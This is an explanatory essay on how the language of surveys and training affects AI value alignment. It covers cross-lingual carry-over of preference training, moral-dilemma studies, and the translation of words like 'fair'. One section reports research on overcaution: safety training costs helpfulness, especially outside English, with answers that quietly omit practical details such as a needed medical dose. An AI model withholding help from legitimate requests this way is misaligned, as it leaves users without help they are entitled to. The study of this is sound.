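Comparing datasets doesn't isolate the effect of language, because they differ in other ways too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in an English dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the only one of the three designed around several languages, but it also has different annotators, prompts and instructions, and deliberately varied replies.

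| Dataset | Languages | Source of the prompts | Main obstacle to measuring a language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment survey | 5 | Translated from English | Indians chose their language |
| Community Alignment dataset | 5 | Translated from English, plus annotators' own | Assignment by proficiency, and different replies in each language |
| PRISM | About 99% English | Participants | Almost nothing to compare |
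| HelpSteer3-Preference | English and 13 others | Chatbot users | Different prompts and annotation companies |
| CARE | 3 | Mostly native speakers | Different questions and very few annotators |
| IndoPref | Indonesian | Native speakers | Only one language |
| compar:IA | About 89% French | Visitors to the site | No information about who voted |
| PLURAL | English | AI models, from survey answers | Nobody compared the replies |

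To identify a language effect, researchers would have to randomly assign bilingual people to a language and show them the same prompts and replies in careful translation. None of these datasets has that design. The closest is a test of AI judges by Wiyono and colleagues, who had models predict which Indonesian replies people preferred, once with instructions in English and once in Indonesian. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.5% when the instructions were in Indonesian, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. Only the language of the instructions differed, so the comparison isolates its effect, but it measures how well models follow instructions rather than what people value.

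Meta could almost have run the experiment with people. Every Indian annotator had to know some English, and many of those assigned to English probably read Hindi well. But the survey was too small to detect a five-point difference on a single prompt, which takes about 1,600 people per language when support is near 50%. Each participant saw only a third of the prompts, so about 500 Indians read any one prompt in each language, and not all of them would have been bilingual. Combining answers across prompts would have made small differences easier to detect.

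A new dataset could also control for where the replies come from. Hindi speakers and English speakers would each write some of the prompts and replies, and a team would translate everything into the other language. If people reading Hindi favoured family duty more often whichever language the material was first written in, English patterns in a model's replies or errors from translating in only one direction would be unlikely to explain the difference.

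Researchers could use one group of bilingual annotators instead of two separate groups. Community Alignment's annotators completed a median of 26 conversations each, so a bilingual annotator could do about half of them in Hindi and half in English, with the language of each conversation chosen at random. Researchers could then compare each person's choices in the two languages. Nobody would see the same prompt twice, so annotators couldn't simply repeat an earlier answer.

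## Whether trained models keep the same values across languages

If a developer gathers values in English and trains a model on them, those values may or may not carry over when users write in Swahili. If they do, people who read English have decided how the model treats everyone. If they don't, the public input hasn't shaped how the model responds to Swahili speakers.

Suppose that English-speaking participants preferred the reply that puts the young man's own plans first, and the developer trained on their choices. If the preference carries over, the woman in Nairobi will get similar advice in Swahili, although nobody asked her neighbour who reads no English. If it doesn't, the advice will depend on whatever the model had already learned about families. A developer can find out by testing the model in both languages before and after training:

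carry-over = change in the Swahili answers ÷ change in the English answers

A result of 1 means the training had the same effect in both languages, and 0 means it had no effect in Swahili. A result of 1 is welcome if people approved the principle in every language, but harder to defend if only English readers voted on it.

### Training on English party manifestos

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested carry-over with a method similar to the one developers use on preference datasets. They first asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their opinions differed little between languages. That result alone doesn't show carry-over, because a model could have learned similar opinions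 separately in each language.

The researchers therefore trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on preference pairs in English only. They built the pairs from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements in English-language party manifestos. For a left-leaning version, the preferred answer agreed with the left-wing statements and disagreed with the right-wing ones. For a right-leaning version, the preferences were reversed. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without a separate reward model.

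Opinions moved almost uniformly in all five languages. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. The main exception to this consistency in Llama was the right-leaning version's view of the welfare state. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because both models had started left-leaning. Someone using the right-leaning model in German would get answers further to the right than before, although the new training data contained no German.

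This is strong evidence that a model's opinions carry over between languages, but only for Western European languages with plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues expect opinions in languages with less text to follow English too, since a model has less material from which to learn a different opinion.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) studied a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts. The researchers then trained one copy on examples of general helpfulness and another on computer code, all in English. The helpfulness examples removed much of the compassion, while the code did not. The copy trained on code scored 32 points higher than the other on English questions about animals, and 26 points higher on questions in other languages, such as Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The gap in other languages was therefore about 0.8 times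 the gap in English.

Seawell and colleagues also report that an effect on general moral reasoning did not carry over to other languages. The coding copy led by 25.5 points on an English test, but not on a test with equal numbers of English, Malay and Hindi questions. On the mixed test, it was 1.1 points behind overall, 0.8 behind in Malay and 5.3 behind in Hindi, so it must have been only about three points ahead in English. Most of the effect had apparently vanished in English too, so the mixed test provides little evidence about whether the effect carries over between languages.

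### Uneven effects of safety training

Research on safety training also suggests that training in English may not work in every language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training in English alone doesn't ensure safe answers in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that, in the models' internal activity, requests in languages with little training text are only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the differences in safety between languages.

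Safety training can also make a model less helpful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured whether this loss of helpfulness is the same across languages. It compared four large open models with versions that lacked the safety training, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

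After safety training, models lost more helpfulness in most other languages than in English, and in many they also gained less protection against harmful requests. The drop in helpfulness was often hard to notice because the models still answered but gave fewer practical details. Qwen3 was the exception, losing less helpfulness outside English, apparently because its safety training had less effect there.

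Yoon and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen3 model on safety examples that were all in English. The judge preferred the version trained without those examples in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in an average of only 41.6% across four other languages. The safety examples therefore hurt the model's results most in English, the language they were written in.

This adds a third possibility for public input, that a value carries over in a distorted form. Suppose participants vote in English for a chatbot that is careful with medical questions. Its English answers might add a sensible warning, while its Thai answers might leave out the dose the user needs. A test that counted only refusals would miss this difference.

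Researchers are working on methods to make safety more consistent across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes one that works directly on the gap between a model's scores for safe and unsafe answers across languages, without needing new preference pairs in each language. Consistency makes sense for bomb-making instructions, which nearly everyone wants a chatbot to refuse. Applying a similar method to questions about family duty could spread one language group's preference more efficiently without making it more representative.

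### Judging replies in another language

Developers often train models on the judgements of a reward model or chatbot instead of directly on people's answers. Either can misapply the public's values in languages where its judgements are less accurate.

*CRISP* (2026) cites evidence that reward models do worse outside English and have trouble with preferences that depend on culture. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that reward models and AI judges give in different languages, and its title points to another problem, inflated scores for languages with less training text. Whether inflation matters depends on what the developer compares. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every Swahili reply, then

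score = quality of the reply + language bonus

The bonus cancels out when the model chooses between two Swahili replies, but not when the developer keeps every reply above a fixed score or compares a Swahili reply with an English one. A reward model that can't distinguish a tactful Swahili reply from a rude one is a more serious problem, because it fails even when both replies are in Swahili.

Some models judge values much more consistently across languages than others. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), when models were given only definitions, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages, while Claude Opus 4.6's differed by less than 12. Detailed scoring instructions tended to narrow the gap, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 16 points to 11. A constitution that explains its principles at length might also narrow the gap, though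 this experiment didn't test that.

Whether a principle is phrased as a command or a statement could also affect how consistently a model behaves across languages. *Imperative Interference* (2026) suggests that commands carry different force in different languages, and predicts that models trained on principles phrased as statements would behave more consistently. Nearly all the principles in the 2023 American constitution are commands. But the prediction comes from experiments with instructions in prompts, not from training models on constitutions.

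There seems to be no published test of how one constitution works across languages. Researchers could run one by repeating, in several languages, the 2023 comparison of two constitutions. If the model trained on the public constitution declined to tell a very scary story in English but told one in Spanish, the principle about being "least scary" would not have carried over to Spanish.

### Question language and reasoning language

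The language of a prompt can change the values a model expresses in its answer. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different cultural values in Chinese and English. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and they can do so in a different language from the question.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effect of the language a model reads from the effect of the language it reasons in. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. To find out why such verdicts change, the researchers also had models read dilemmas in English and reason in Chinese, and vice versa.

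One study tested 13 models, nine of them in all four language combinations, on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. It measured how often each model judged the narrator to have acted wrongly, then changed one language at a time.

| Dilemmas | Average shift from changing the question's language | Average shift from changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
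| Chinese dataset | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |

The reasoning language had about twice as much effect as the question's language on how harsh a model was overall. But for most models, the two changed about the same number of individual verdicts, and for four of the nine, the question's language changed clearly more on the Chinese dataset. More of the changes caused by the question's language must have cancelled out, with some verdicts becoming harsher and others more lenient. The average matters to someone checking whether a model is too lenient, but a user with one dilemma cares whether the verdict on it would change.

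The models ranked moral considerations such as harm and loyalty in much the same order of importance in every combination, even as they became more or less lenient. Li and colleagues argue that developers may be able to correct the changes in leniency by adjusting how severe a model is, without teaching it new priorities.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation a model writes, which may not match how it reaches its verdict. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers also told models to act as native Chinese speakers, so some of the effect could come from the role-play. Asking models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. Some models ignored instructions to reason in English about a Chinese question, but among those that complied, the reasoning language still affected average harshness more than the question's language did.

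A developer could make a model's verdicts more consistent across languages by having it always reason in English. A Swahili speaker would then get an answer closer to the one an English speaker gets, which is an improvement only if the English answer suits both.

### Moral tests in more languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It used four sets of moral questions, one of which has judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. On that set, a model's answers in Hindi are scored against the judgements of Hindi speakers rather than a translated American answer.

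| Language | Agreement with that language's speakers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers best, but the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models hold foreign values. The measure, weighted F1, penalises a model that keeps giving the same answer. If a yes-or-no question divides people evenly, always answering "yes" scores 0.33, almost exactly the Hindi figure. Some models may have handled the Hindi questions badly. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more with one another, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

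The reasons given for the verdicts varied less across languages. The best-performing model's explanations appealed most often to consequences in five of the six languages, but relied more on duties in Hindi. Farid and colleagues also found few consistent links between the models' choices and the moral values of the people who judged the same dilemmas, so a model that writes fluent Arabic may not reason as its Arabic-speaking users would.

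Findings on political topics depend heavily on the measure used. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, including Swahili, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the model did, whereas Weeber and colleagues had found larger differences between models than between languages.

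The wider range of languages may explain part of the contrast. But each neutral passage is also scored against the same model's arguments in the same language. If a model argues less forcefully for immigration in Thai, its neutral passages could score closer to the pro-immigration side without having changed.

Only 12% of the total variation was systematic. Language accounted for about 7% of the total and the choice of model for just over 1%. The 88% that wasn't systematic came from differences between passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of their prompts, so the language effect may include the translator's choices. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't fix the problem with a single correction for each language.

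### Why Arabic can't stand for Saudi Arabia

Asseri and Asseri (2026) show in *Calibrated to Whom?* why it is risky to test whether a model reflects Arab values by asking it questions in Arabic, as some researchers do. They studied JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 survey questions about values as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched in age and gender.

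They compared the gap between JEV's Saudi and American answers with the gap in published country scores by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each gap consists of six numbers, one for each dimension, such as individualism. If **d** is JEV's gap and **h** is Hofstede's, the share of the national contrast that JEV reproduces is

share = (**d** · **h**) ÷ (**h** · **h**)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The share is 100% if the two gaps are identical and 50% if JEV's gap is half the size in every dimension. It can also be close to 100% when some dimensions are wrong, because errors can offset one another. For example, JEV's Saudi personas scored lower than its American personas on long-term orientation, while Hofstede's Saudi score is higher than his American score.

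The researchers then varied the language of the survey questions and of the persona description separately:

| Persona description | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| In Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Arabic questions lowered the share by 29.5 points on average. An Arabic persona description lowered it by only 3.9 points, and the uncertainty range includes zero. When asked in English whether people should never break an organisation's rules, the Saudi personas agreed more than the American ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference almost disappeared when the question was asked in Arabic.

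JEV's answers in English described Saudis and Americans as having different views about rules, but a researcher who saw only the Arabic answers might conclude that the model treats their views as similar. This exploratory study tested one model. It also used a single Arabic translation, so it can't show whether the difference shrank because of Arabic itself or because of that translator's wording.

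Asseri and Asseri also asked the questions without a persona. In their main set-up, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV's answers in the expected Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions. In the other set-ups, it did so on three or four dimensions, about as many as expected by chance.

Other models show a similar problem. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Changing only the language moved their answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this brought the answers at most 0.012 closer to those of people interviewed in that language, and in some cases moved them as much as 0.034 further away.

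Naming a country usually worked better than using its language, especially when the researchers asked a model to predict how someone there would answer. A language also doesn't reliably identify a country. The English interviews in Wedgwood and colleagues' data came from Britain, Kenya and the United States, and the Arabic ones from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

A change in a model's answers is also no evidence that people's answers would change. Li and colleagues note that people can also judge some moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but they call the comparison imperfect. A bilingual Kenyan who reads about the young man's father in Swahili may remember a grandparent's illness, while a model's Swahili answer depends on its training data, its safety training and how well it handles the language.

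Having a model play 1,000 bilingual Kenyans would cost much less than recruiting them, but the results would describe the model. Even if the model and real Kenyans both favoured family duty more in Swahili, they could do so for different reasons, and their answers to other questions might not match.

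## Whether language effects misrepresent people's values

Suppose the woman in Nairobi would put the reply about the young man's duty to his father first in Swahili but third in English. A project that asks her only in English will record her English ranking and never learn about the Swahili one. That sounds unfair to her, but it isn't obvious that the project has got her values wrong. An argument against such projects could go like this:

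1. Some people's answers depend on the language of the question.
2. A project that uses one language records only the answers people give in that language.
3. Those answers are no better a guide to people's values than the ones they would have given in another language.
4. The difference is large enough to change the principles a developer adopts or the model it trains.

It follows that the choice of language, and not people's values alone, settles part of what the developer encodes.

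This conclusion is weaker than the claim that English surveys misrepresent people. A survey can misrepresent the woman's values only if she already has some, but the conclusion could be true even of people who had no opinion until somebody asked.

### Do enough answers change?

A sceptic can point out that many of the effects in the experiments with bilinguals were small, that some topics showed no effect, and that none of the questions were about how an AI model should behave.

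But the first premise is only about some people, and an average can hide how many. Suppose 10% of bilingual Kenyans switch to the reply about duty when they read Swahili, and another 10% switch away from it. The average stays the same, although one person in five changed their answer. Random assignment can't reveal these switches because it measures only the average.

In a vote, those changes would cancel out. The premise is therefore safe, but for some rules it may not matter.

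### Other answers that nobody records

The second premise is hard to deny, but a critic could object that, by the same reasoning, no survey represents anyone. Every survey leaves out answers that people might have given on another day, in a better mood, or to a question with "forbid" in place of "allow".

Moods mostly average out over many people, but language and wording can each push many answers in the same direction, so both need testing.

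An English-only survey also treats participants unequally. A Londoner answers in her first language, while a Kenyan who grew up speaking Luo answers in one she learned later. Any effect of using a second language changes only the Kenyan's answer.

Offering more languages doesn't make the premise false, because each participant still gives one answer in one language. But it lets the participant, rather than the organisers, choose that language.

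### If one answer is a mistake

The third premise is the most difficult because it depends on what a value is. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* quotes a comparison between values and body temperature. On this view, the woman's value exists before anyone measures it, and she reports it as best she can, possibly with some bias. If her English and Swahili answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and researchers could use a better method to find out which.

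Some economists treat inconsistent choices this way. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first gave people an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries and could revise any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices, which suggests they saw the original ones as mistakes.

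In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar method with about 600 Cornell students making hypothetical retirement investments. They showed students which of their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. The researchers regard the reconsidered choices as the better measure of what people want.

The equivalent rule for a bilingual survey would be "My ranking shouldn't depend on which language I read". If the woman accepts that rule and then changes her English ranking, she has identified the mistake herself. On this view, a project should improve its translations, check that people understood, and let them reconsider.

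This view implies that one answer may be better than the other, so it supports English-only surveys only if the English answer is the better one. If the woman misread a reply in English, or if Dias Costa is right that a second language makes moral reasons harder to express, the survey has misrepresented her in the plainest sense, which would be worse than what the argument alleges.

### If both answers are real

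A person can be deferential at her grandmother's table and blunt in a budget meeting without being mistaken in either place. In the same way, both of the woman's rankings might be accurate. She may be thinking as a daughter and niece when she answers in Swahili, and as someone with a career when she answers in English.

Work by the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who moved from Poland to Australia, supports this view. In *English* (2006), she argues that a language carries the values of the people who have used it, and that bilinguals know this best because they live in two cultures. Her daughters grew up speaking Polish and English. When they complained to her in Polish, they borrowed the English word "fair", saying *to nie fair* ("that's not fair"). Wierzbicka found the idea alien and, within a family, hurtful.

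On this view, a project should ask people in the language of the setting where they will use the model. If the woman would ask a chatbot for family advice in Swahili, her Swahili ranking should guide that advice, and her English ranking could guide advice about work.

This idea is appealing but hard to carry out. Many people in Nairobi mix Swahili and English in the same conversation, so language doesn't reliably identify the setting. Training in one language can also change a model's answers in others, making it hard to keep the two sets of preferences separate. And the woman may want some values, such as honesty, to hold everywhere. If her answers about honesty differed between languages, she might well call one of them a mistake.

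### If there was no settled value

Slovic defends a third possibility, that people often construct a preference while answering. The evidence comes largely from cases where asking about the same options in two ways produced opposite answers.

In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein went to a Las Vegas casino and offered people two bets:

- **The safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
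- **The long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People chose each about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

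The same thing happens with questions about public values. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. These results make it hard to say how much people valued saving an extra life.

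These experiments changed the form of the question, not its language. Extending their findings to bilinguals is reasonable if language also changes what people notice or remember. *The Construction of Preference*, a later book by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes people as building preferences from whatever cues are available, and the language of a question could be such a cue.

Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The woman may have firm views about her duty to her own parents but none about what a chatbot should tell a stranger. There is also some evidence that preferences are stable. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. They conclude that people construct preferences for the decision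 at hand, but the participants must already have had some preferences to return to.

If people construct their answers, organisers can't just collect existing values. Slovic quotes earlier work with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, which compares survey designers to architects rather than archaeologists. On this view, the designers' job is to help people build "a defensible expression of value". In practice, this means giving participants the main considerations on each side and time to think, and recording how the process worked.

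It also gives organisers a lot of influence. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about doctors. If a patient's preference forms while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create it and must take care not to dominate. A company that writes the questions, supplies the replies and picks the language is in much the same position.

This view supports the third premise only partly. Neither answer can be a better guide to a value that didn't exist, but one can be based on a better understanding of the replies. If the woman understood all four replies in Swahili but missed the tone of two in English, a developer has good reason to prefer her Swahili ranking, even if she had no opinion the day before.

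The three views probably fit different people and different questions, so the third premise isn't true in general. It holds when a person understands both versions well and stands by both answers, or when she had no settled opinion and could have formed one equally well in either language.

### Why "fair" is hard to translate

Some differences come from a single word. Philosophers call a word "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which praises someone and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Good" is thin because it praises someone without describing her much. Translating a thick word requires matching both the evaluation and the description, and often no single word does.

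Wierzbicka argues that the English word "fair" has no exact equivalent in any other language. On her analysis, calling an action unfair implies that people are doing something together under rules they all accept, and that someone has broken those rules in a way that harms another person, who is entitled to object. She points out that English speakers might call a king just but not fair, because a king and his subjects aren't doing something together.

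The words closest to "fair" in other languages apply to different things. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is *pas juste*. They mentioned cheating at games and cutting unequal slices of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. The English edition translated the phrase as "not fair", although few English speakers would call breaking things unfair.

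Wierzbicka also retells a story about two friends in Australia. Ann, an Aboriginal woman whose daughter has been sick, asks Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Janet refuses because everyone has to buy food in the morning, and opening for Ann would mean opening for others. She gives Ann some of her own bread, but Ann feels that Janet isn't being a good sister to her. Janet is applying the same rule to everyone, as fairness seems to require, while Ann expects special treatment because of their relationship. Asking both women in a survey whether a chatbot should be fair would frame the question in Janet's terms.

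In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman doubts that having a word for something has much effect on thought. He gives examples of "fair play" from before 1500, earlier than the ones Wierzbicka relies on. He also discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers around the world range from 26% to 48%, so people in many places offer much more than the minimum. Liberman had seen no good evidence that language explains the variation.

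Readers of the post also disagreed about individual languages. One wrote that Slovenian *pošten* matches "fair" almost exactly. A Swedish reader said the same of *rättvis*, but another pointed out that the related noun *rättvisa* means "justice". That made it hard to translate the philosopher John Rawls's theory of "justice as fairness" into Swedish, and his translator settled on a phrase closer to "justice as reasonableness".

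Wierzbicka points out that words for fairness don't match one to one across languages, which is enough to cause trouble for a survey. A Swahili translator working on "AI should treat users fairly" might choose *haki*, which also covers justice and rights, or *usawa*, which is closer to equality. Swahili speakers could support one version and reject the other without being inconsistent. Wierzbicka's stronger claim, that fairness can hardly guide people whose language lacks the word, goes too far, because people can object to a cheat without having a word for the offence.

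### Disagreeing or talking past each other

Suppose the rule about fairness gets much less support in Swahili than in English. The two groups may want chatbots to behave differently, or they may understand the rule differently. The philosophers of language W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson help distinguish these cases.

Quine imagined a translator who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translation "rabbit" fits, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because nobody sees one without the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine concluded that rival translations can fit everything speakers do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

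If that is right, there may sometimes be no fact about whether *haki* means "fair". However, Quine thought the problem arises even between speakers of the same language, so it is not a reason to avoid multilingual surveys in particular. In passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he says that translations can still be better or worse, depending on how smoothly people converse and negotiate with them. A project can apply that standard by counting a translation of a rule as good enough if English and Swahili speakers can use their versions to agree on which replies the rule allows.

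Davidson argued that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* illustrates this with a society whose members seem to have mostly false beliefs about trees. We should suspect that we have mistranslated their word for "tree". Similarly, if Swahili speakers seemed to reject fairness in nearly every case, the organisers should check the translation first. If the two groups agreed about most cases but disagreed about the young man and his father, the disagreement would more likely be real.

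Some critics don't accept this reasoning for values because they think moral words are more like "amusing" than "tree". People find very different things amusing, so a lot of disagreement about jokes doesn't suggest a bad translation.

What people want the model to do also matters to a developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Hare, in which groups all use the word "good" to recommend things but apply it to different things. Hare thought these groups really disagree, even if the word refers to different properties for each. Two groups that mean different things by "fair" may likewise want different replies from the same chatbot.

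The most useful check is to replace the disputed word, "fair", with cases. Organisers could describe a user who asks for special help because of a sick child, show both groups the same possible replies, and ask which they prefer. If the groups choose the same replies, they probably understood "fair" differently, and the rule needs another word. If they choose different replies, a better translation of "fair" won't resolve the disagreement.

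The cases need translation too, but they should be easier to translate. *Quine on Meaning and Translation* (2009) quotes Quine as saying that translations can differ less when a sentence is closely tied to what people can observe. There are fewer ways to translate "He visits his father every Sunday" than "He treats his father fairly".

### How far a language effect can move a result

The fourth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take an invented survey of 1,000 people, 700 of whom answer in a second language. Suppose this lowers those people's support for a rule by eight percentage points and has no effect on the other 300. Total support falls by

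0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points

If a rule needs 60% to pass, the effect on the result depends on how popular the rule was to begin with:

| Support if everyone used their first language | Recorded support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69.4% | Passes either way |
| 63% | 57.4% | Fails because of the language |
| 50% | 44.4% | Fails either way |

Only rules with 60% to 65.6% support would wrongly fail. If the survey had 100 rules, with support spread evenly between 40% and 90%, about 11 would fall in that range. This assumes the language lowers support for every rule by the same amount, which is unlikely.

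Whether a language effect matters also depends on how the developer selects rules. If the developer takes the 50 most popular rules instead of using a fixed cut-off, an equal drop in support for every rule doesn't change the selection, because the order stays the same. A language effect then matters only if it changes support for some rules more than others, which could easily happen if it affects rules about family but not rules about accuracy.

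#### The developer's own influence

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the developer's choices matter far more than language effects. OpenAI, for instance, didn't adopt every change its survey suggested. If a company can reject a rule that 90% of respondents support, a difference of 5.6 points seems trivial.

The developer's choices probably matter more than language in most cases. But reviewers can't easily correct a language effect, because they may never see a rule that fell below the cut-off as a result. A company can explain why it rejected a popular rule, but it doesn't have to explain a language effect that no one measured.

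Reviewers may also share the outlook that the language favours. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely. Claude's answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and furthest from those of Libya. When Pourdavood rephrased the questions as requests for advice, stating the user's country changed the tone of the advice but not the values behind it.

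Pourdavood suggests that a constitution may reinforce the bias in a model's training data if the people who wrote the constitution come from the same culture that dominates the data. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't compare Claude with an otherwise identical model trained without a constitution. It also tested a model released before Anthropic's current constitution.

It also found that Claude's position lay outside the range of national averages on most of the questions. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a national average mixes people who disagree and so rarely comes close to either end of a scale. A single person with firm opinions could also fall outside the range on many questions.

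The fourth premise therefore holds for close votes on rules that language affects. For most other rules, the developer probably has more influence by choosing whom to ask, what to put to a vote and which results to accept.

### What the remedies cost

Organisers have at least four ways to reduce language effects or make them visible.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
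|---|---|---|---|
| People answer in their own language | Second-language effort, and the exclusion of people who don't read English | Translating and checking everything in each language | Versions that don't quite match |
| Drafting in several languages at once | Words such as "fair" that lack a close counterpart | More time, and too many versions to manage beyond a few languages | Bilinguals who still answer differently |
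| Bilinguals reconcile their two answers | Misreadings and other mistakes | Several sessions per person | People who know only one of the languages |
| Publishing results by language | Differences that an overall average hides | Larger samples for small language groups | The cause of the difference |

Letting people answer in their own language widens participation the most, so it should usually come first. But it can be expensive, since TRAPD requires two translators for each language and covering every first language in Nairobi could take dozens of versions. A cheaper option is to offer a few widely spoken languages and let people pick the one they would naturally use to discuss the subject.

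Drafting in several languages at once would catch problems with "fair" before the wording is final. An English speaker and a Swahili speaker might replace "treat users fairly" with "give every user the same help, whoever they are". The new rule is easier to translate but narrower, and some people who liked the original may not want it. A team that removes every word that is hard to translate may also remove the ideas people care about most.

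#### Asking bilinguals to reconcile their answers

Letting bilinguals compare their own rankings in both languages would be the most informative remedy. Each person would rank the replies in one language, chosen at random, and then in the other a week or two later. The organisers would then show both rankings side by side and ask whether the person wants to change either.

The responses would help show which of the three views fits. Someone who says "I misread that one" has found a mistake. Someone who keeps both rankings and explains when each applies has two real answers. If a person changes her mind again a month later, she may never have had a settled preference.

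The method's final conversation also takes place in a language, and an English-speaking moderator might nudge people toward their English answers. Organisers could let people use both languages, or assign the moderator's language at random. They should also ask people beforehand, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, whether they think their answers ought to match. Otherwise, participants may change their answers to match just because someone has pointed out a difference.

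Lottery choices are also easier to reconcile, because the options are the same in every version. A Swahili reply and its English counterpart may differ slightly in meaning, so the woman could be right to rank them differently. Her explanation would then reveal a fault in the translation.

Doing this for every rule would take too long, but a project could invite 200 bilingual participants to look at the ten rules closest to the cut-off, where a change is most likely to affect the result.

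#### Publishing results by language

Publishing results by language takes little work if the project has recorded which language each person used. The main difficulty is small groups. With 50 people in a language, a result near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the organisers should publish that range too. They should also say whether participants chose their language, because if they did, any difference between languages could reflect who chose each one.

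A project with little money could start by recording participants' languages and publishing the results, then spend what it has on translating into the languages that would bring in the most new people. It could leave reconciliation until a vote is close enough to justify the effort.
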